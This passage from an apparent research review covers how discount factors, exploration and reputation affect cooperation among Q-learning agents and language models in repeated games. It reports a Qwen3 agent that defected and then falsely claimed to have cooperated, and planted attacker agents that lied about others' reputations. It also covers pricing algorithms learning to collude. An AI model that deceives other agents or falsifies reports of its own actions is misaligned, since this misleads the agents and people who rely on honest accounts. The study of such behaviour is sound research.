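Q-learners that explore little follow the third column more closely than people do. They cooperate in at most 9% of rounds when the needed probability is 0.22 or more, and in at least 31% when it is 0.16 or less. These programs have no beliefs about their partner's strategy, but their cooperation probably tracks the needed probability because both depend on the same payoffs. The needed probability is low when mutual cooperation has a high payoff and being exploited causes only a small loss, and these conditions also help a program learn to cooperate.

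When the programs explore little, they cooperate less than people in all 12 versions, although four of the differences are not statistically significant. The results aren't fully comparable, because the figures for people include the rounds in which they were still learning, while those for the programs come only from the end of a very long training. People also change partners between games.

### Design choices can matter as much as patience

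The average cooperation rate can be far from the rate of a typical pair. With a reward of 40 and δ = 0.9, programs that explore little cooperate in 39% of rounds on average, but the standard deviation across pairs is 45 percentage points. That is close to the maximum possible for this average, so most pairs must cooperate almost always or almost never. A higher δ then mainly raises the share of pairs that end up cooperating.

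Exploration makes the programs respond more sharply to δ. With a reward of 40, programs that explore a lot cooperate in 20% of rounds when δ = 0.9 and in 85% when δ = 0.95. The grim-trigger threshold for this reward is only 0.40, so anyone relying on it would expect far more cooperation at δ = 0.9 than 20%. With a reward of 32 and δ = 0.95, however, more exploration lowers the cooperation rate from 38% to 8%. This suggests that much of the cooperation among the less exploratory programs was a mistake they hadn't explored enough to correct.

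The learning rate, or step size, also affects how often the programs defect. Kasberger and colleagues pooled the four versions with a reward of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9. At the smallest learning rate they tried, 0.05, about 70% of the programs learned to always defect, compared with about 20% at higher rates. Raising δ from 0.75 to 0.9 changes behaviour by a similar amount in some versions, so a researcher who tests only one learning rate could easily mistake the effect of a poor setting for a lack of patience.

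A longer memory allows more elaborate punishments, but it has no consistent effect on cooperation. If the programs explore little, those that remember two or three rounds usually cooperate no more than those that remember one. With a reward of 48 and δ = 0.95, for example, the cooperation rate is 60% with one round of memory, 49% with two and 46% with three. If the programs explore a lot, a second round of memory raises the rate to 97% with a reward of 40 and δ = 0.95, and to almost 100% with a reward of 48 and δ of 0.9 or more. It doesn't help with a reward of 40 and δ = 0.9, where the rate stays below 20%.

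### Cooperation without a threat

A program that remembers one round only has to choose an action after each of four possible results, so Kasberger and colleagues could read the learned strategies directly from the programs' estimates. The table shows how often each strategy appeared among programs that explore little. The first number in each cell is for δ = 0.9 and the second is for δ = 0.95.

| Learned strategy | When it cooperates | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
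|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Never | 43%, 23% | 3%, 3% |
| Always cooperate | Always | 6%, 13% | 11%, 7% |
| Tit-for-tat | After the other agent cooperated | 7%, 19% | 8%, 6% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | After both chose the same action | 18%, 18% | 15%, 10% |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | After both defected | 7%, 9% | 56%, 64% |
| Other | | 18%, 18% | 7%, 10% |

None of the programs learned grim trigger. With the highest reward, most learned win-shift, lose-shift, a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues had not found in earlier research. When two programs both use it, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half of all rounds. More programs learn it when δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, so their average cooperation falls from 66% to 60%.

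Neither program punishes the other for breaking this pattern. Suppose both are due to cooperate and one defects instead. It gets 50 rather than 48. Both programs defect in the next round, as they would have anyway, and then cooperate again. The defector therefore gains 2 with no later loss, however patient it is.

The programs can still settle on this pattern if their estimates are out of date. With δ = 0.9, starting from a round in which the pattern calls for cooperation, a program earns a discounted average of 37.1 per round if it keeps to the alternation and 37.3 if it defects once. But a program might have learned what follows a lone defection early in training, when both programs were defecting all the time. It would then expect 25 in every later round and value the defection at only 27.5. As exploration fades, the program may never correct this estimate, and so may keep cooperating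 to avoid a punishment that its partner would not carry out.

Kasberger and colleagues explain how a pair can get into this pattern. Both programs start out defecting. If their estimates for defecting fall below those for cooperating at about the same time, both switch and get 48 instead of 25, which reinforces the switch. This takes some luck, so it doesn't happen in every pair. When the researchers kept exploration at 5% or more throughout, fewer programs learned the pattern, but some still did. Programs also still learned it when the researchers changed the initial estimates.

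Win-stay, lose-shift, by contrast, does punish. After a lone defection, both programs defect for one round and then cooperate again. With a reward of 40, the defector gains 10 and then loses 15, so the threat deters it if δ is at least 0.67. With a reward of 48, it gains 2 and loses 23. But with a reward of 32, it gains 18 and loses only 7, so no discount factor is high enough. (Kasberger and colleagues call the strategy an equilibrium in that version when δ = 0.95, but these payoffs rule it out.)

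Programs that explore a lot learn win-stay, lose-shift more often than any other strategy in the four most favourable versions. Consistent with this, they cooperate a great deal when one round of punishment is clearly enough to deter defection, but hardly at all with a reward of 32, where 92% always defect even when δ = 0.95. More exploration therefore seems to replace accidental cooperation with cooperation that rests on a real threat of punishment.

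People rely on punishment much more consistently than learning programs do. When δ is at least 0.9 and the reward is at least 40, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and close variants of them account for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. In the same versions of the game, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift together account for 16% to 37% among programs that explore little. This may overstate how many programs cooperate under threat of punishment, because Kasberger and colleagues' classification ignores how a program starts, and two tit-for-tat programs that start by defecting will keep defecting.

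### What high prices reveal about threats

Economists became interested in these programs mainly because firms might use them to set prices. Kasberger and colleagues recount that, in simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021), Q-learners often learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again, which looks like punishment followed by a return to cooperation. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, collusion rose with δ only when δ was already fairly high.

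Such a fall in prices is evidence of punishment, but an observer has to compare it with what would have happened anyway. Two programs that play win-shift, lose-shift also defect together right after a lone defection. An observer who forced one of them to defect and looked only at the next round might mistake this for punishment. The observer would have to compare total payoffs with and without the defection to see that the defector gains.

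Q-learners can cooperate even when they have no memory of past actions and so can't punish each other. Kasberger and colleagues cite three studies that found this. One of them, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), traces the cooperation to a coupling between the programs' estimates. Because the programs learn from the same events, their estimates move together and periodically lead both programs to cooperate.

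This kind of cooperation depends on how the programs update their estimates. Kasberger and colleagues' programs update only the estimate for the action they took. In a pricing game that Asker and colleagues studied, programs that also updated their estimates for the other actions quickly arrived at competitive prices. A regulator that wants to prevent collusion might therefore achieve more by changing the update rule than by making the firms less patient. A designer who wants cooperation could lose it by improving the learning rule.

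### When partners change

Kasberger and colleagues also trained programs in games that end at random, as games between people do. When the same two programs kept meeting in new games, the results hardly changed. But when they put ten programs in a group and assigned new partners after each game, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40.

Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared in these groups, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. The estimates of ten programs probably move together by chance much less often than those of two. There was much less cooperation, and what remained relied mostly on the threat that the folk theorems describe. Larger groups also trained for longer, and Kasberger and colleagues leave open how much of the difference this explains.

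This qualifies the advice that designers should make agents more patient. At δ = 0.9, two programs can seem to cooperate well in testing, but their cooperation depends on having learned together. The same type of program may defect almost all the time when it trains with changing partners.

### Language models that are told a discount factor

A language model can play a game from a description in its prompt, without being trained on that game. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, an earlier version of the same study, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the same games. It cooperated about as often as people at medium rewards and discount factors, but neither the reward nor δ had a significant effect on its behaviour. The model tested was a version of GPT-3.5 that is now long out of date.

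Newer models can respond to δ. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in a donation game. In each round, one of nine agents can pay 1 to give another agent 5. An agent that has donated becomes a recipient next, and no pair meets twice, so the recipient can't repay or punish the donor. But the recipient can publish a message about the donor to all agents, who can then refuse to donate to anyone with a bad reputation.

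A donor that cooperates loses 1 now and can expect 5 in its next turn. If agents refuse to help known defectors, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2. Each agent's prompt includes δ and an instruction to maximize its own discounted payoff. The table gives the share of donors that cooperated, first for games described in the prompt as infinite and then for games with a known last round.

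| Model | Infinite, δ = 0.1 | Infinite, δ = 0.5 | Infinite, δ = 0.99 | Known end, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |
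| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |

DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini behave almost exactly as the theory predicts. They defect when δ is below the threshold of 0.2 and mostly cooperate when it is above. GPT-4o mini cooperates regardless of how the future is described in the prompt, even when all agents defect in every equilibrium. The other models fall in between, and their results are uncertain because Zhu and colleagues ran each condition only five times. For Qwen3 at δ = 0.5, the standard error is 21 percentage points.

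The last column shows the effect of the description alone, because the "infinite" games also stopped after 36 rounds and had the same payoffs. For DeepSeek in thinking mode, changing the description reduced cooperation from 100% to 0%.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded the models' explanations of their choices. With δ = 0.5, the explanation from DeepSeek in thinking mode compared a payoff of about 2 from cooperating with about −0.33 from defecting. Both figures are correct if a donor that defects once then resumes donating but never receives anything again. With δ = 0.1, its explanation was that saving 1 now outweighed the later loss. These explanations may not reveal what produced the choices, but they agree with the pattern in the table.

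### How much of the cooperation rests on reputation?

Without the messages, no agent can punish a donor that defected against someone else. All four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the first four in the table) defected in every round under this condition, even with δ = 0.99. GPT-4o mini still donated in 36% of cases. So a high δ leads the reasoning models to cooperate only if defection has consequences.

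The agents also carry out the punishment. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others donated to it less and less as complaints about it accumulated. When the researchers added two attackers that praised each other and lied about everyone else, with most models the regular agents did better than the attackers.

A message can work as a threat only if the agents understand it in the same way. Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a 0 or a 1. When told that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, o4-mini cooperated in 99% of cases. Without that explanation, it cooperated in only 20%, even though δ was still 0.99. One o4-mini agent reasoned that the signals had no agreed meaning, so cooperating would bring no reliable benefit later. DeepSeek in thinking mode still cooperated in 82% of cases without it being told what the signals meant.

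False reports can undermine cooperation too. When donors could also report on themselves, Qwen3's cooperation fell from 69% to 0%. In one example, a Qwen3 agent defected in the first round and claimed to have cooperated. Its stated reason was that no punishment was credible yet because the agents had no history. The agent had δ and the rules, but it misjudged the consequences of defecting, which depend on what others do after reading the recipient's report.

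Reputation had similar effects in a simulated market where sellers chose between high and low quality and buyers wrote reviews. When DeepSeek played the sellers in thinking mode, 99% of the goods they offered were high quality with reviews, compared with 11% without. o4-mini's sellers offered mostly high-quality goods even without reviews (82%, compared with 83% with them).

### Repetition compared with other remedies

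*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repetition with three other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. It tests six language models, in every combination of partners, on four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models met only once and none of the other three methods was used, all of them defected throughout.

In the repeated version, the same agents meet again after each round with a set probability. In the reputation version, agents change partners but can see their new partner's past interactions. In the third version, agents can let a mediator choose for them, and they know in advance what it will do. In the fourth, they can sign contracts to pay each other depending on their actions.

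Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four methods can support the same improvements. Whenever some outcome is better for every agent than a given equilibrium of the one-round game, each method has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that yields the better outcome. But the methods performed very differently with real models, and mediation and contracts produced the most cooperation. Cooperation from repetition fell sharply when partners varied, much as it did among Q-learners in groups of ten.

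The methods' requirements help explain the difference. In Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. With repetition, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 1/2 and the agents will carry out the threat. A mediator can instead cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent whose partner delegates then gets 2 if it also delegates and at most 1 if it doesn't. A contract can require a lone defector to transfer 1.5 to its partner, which leaves both with 1.5. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does, since an agent gets 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector.

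Neither mediators nor contracts need a discount factor or any memory of past rounds. An agent also doesn't have to guess how its partner will react in later rounds, because the mediator's plan or the contract sets the consequences in the current one. However, the designer has to provide a mediator that agents trust or enforce the contracts, whereas repetition needs no outside authority.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs become more common. Under the four methods, this selection pressure increased cooperation. In the unmodified Prisoner's Dilemma, it would favour defectors, since defecting always yields a higher payoff. The models usually cited self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices, so the cooperation doesn't seem to depend mainly on generosity that further training might remove.

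### What a stated discount factor can show

For people in a laboratory, a higher δ means more rounds on average and more money at stake. For a Q-learner, δ is part of every update and so affects what it learns. Stating δ in a prompt changes neither the stakes nor what the model learns. Zhu and colleagues' agents received no reward, and ignoring δ had no consequences for them. The results show that some models can work out how an agent with a given discount factor should act and then act that way, but not how patient the models would be without the instruction. The questionnaires described earlier produced conflicting results on that question.

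This kind of compliance may be enough for an engineer if the prompt used in deployment describes the incentives accurately. But few real prompts include the probability of another round. Agents would have to estimate it from experience, which Zhu and colleagues' agents did not have to do. Even when the prompt includes the probability, models can respond to it in opposite ways, as Gemini and OpenAI's model did in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*.

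The prompts also helped the agents by describing them as rational and self-interested and, in the main experiments, by explaining how to check for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Leaving out this explanation changed little for the strongest models. Without it, DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini both cooperated in every round of the donation game. But Zhu and colleagues report this test only for δ = 0.99, so it doesn't show whether the models would still have defected at δ = 0.1 without the explanation.

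Language models' training text also includes a lot of writing about these games. A model that recognizes a repeated social dilemma can repeat the standard result, that a high discount factor supports cooperation and a known last round prevents it, without weighing the payoffs of the current game. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have learned ideas about reputation and punishment from human text. The experiment with unexplained signals suggests that this knowledge matters, since o4-mini mostly stopped cooperating when the signals had no familiar meaning.

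A more demanding test would describe an unfamiliar task without stating the discount factor, and vary how often the task actually continues. The experimenter could then change the payoffs to move the threshold while keeping δ fixed. An agent that responds to its incentives should change its behaviour at the new threshold, but one that has only learned to associate patience with cooperation should not. Kasberger and colleagues' design does part of this for Q-learners by varying the reward and δ separately.
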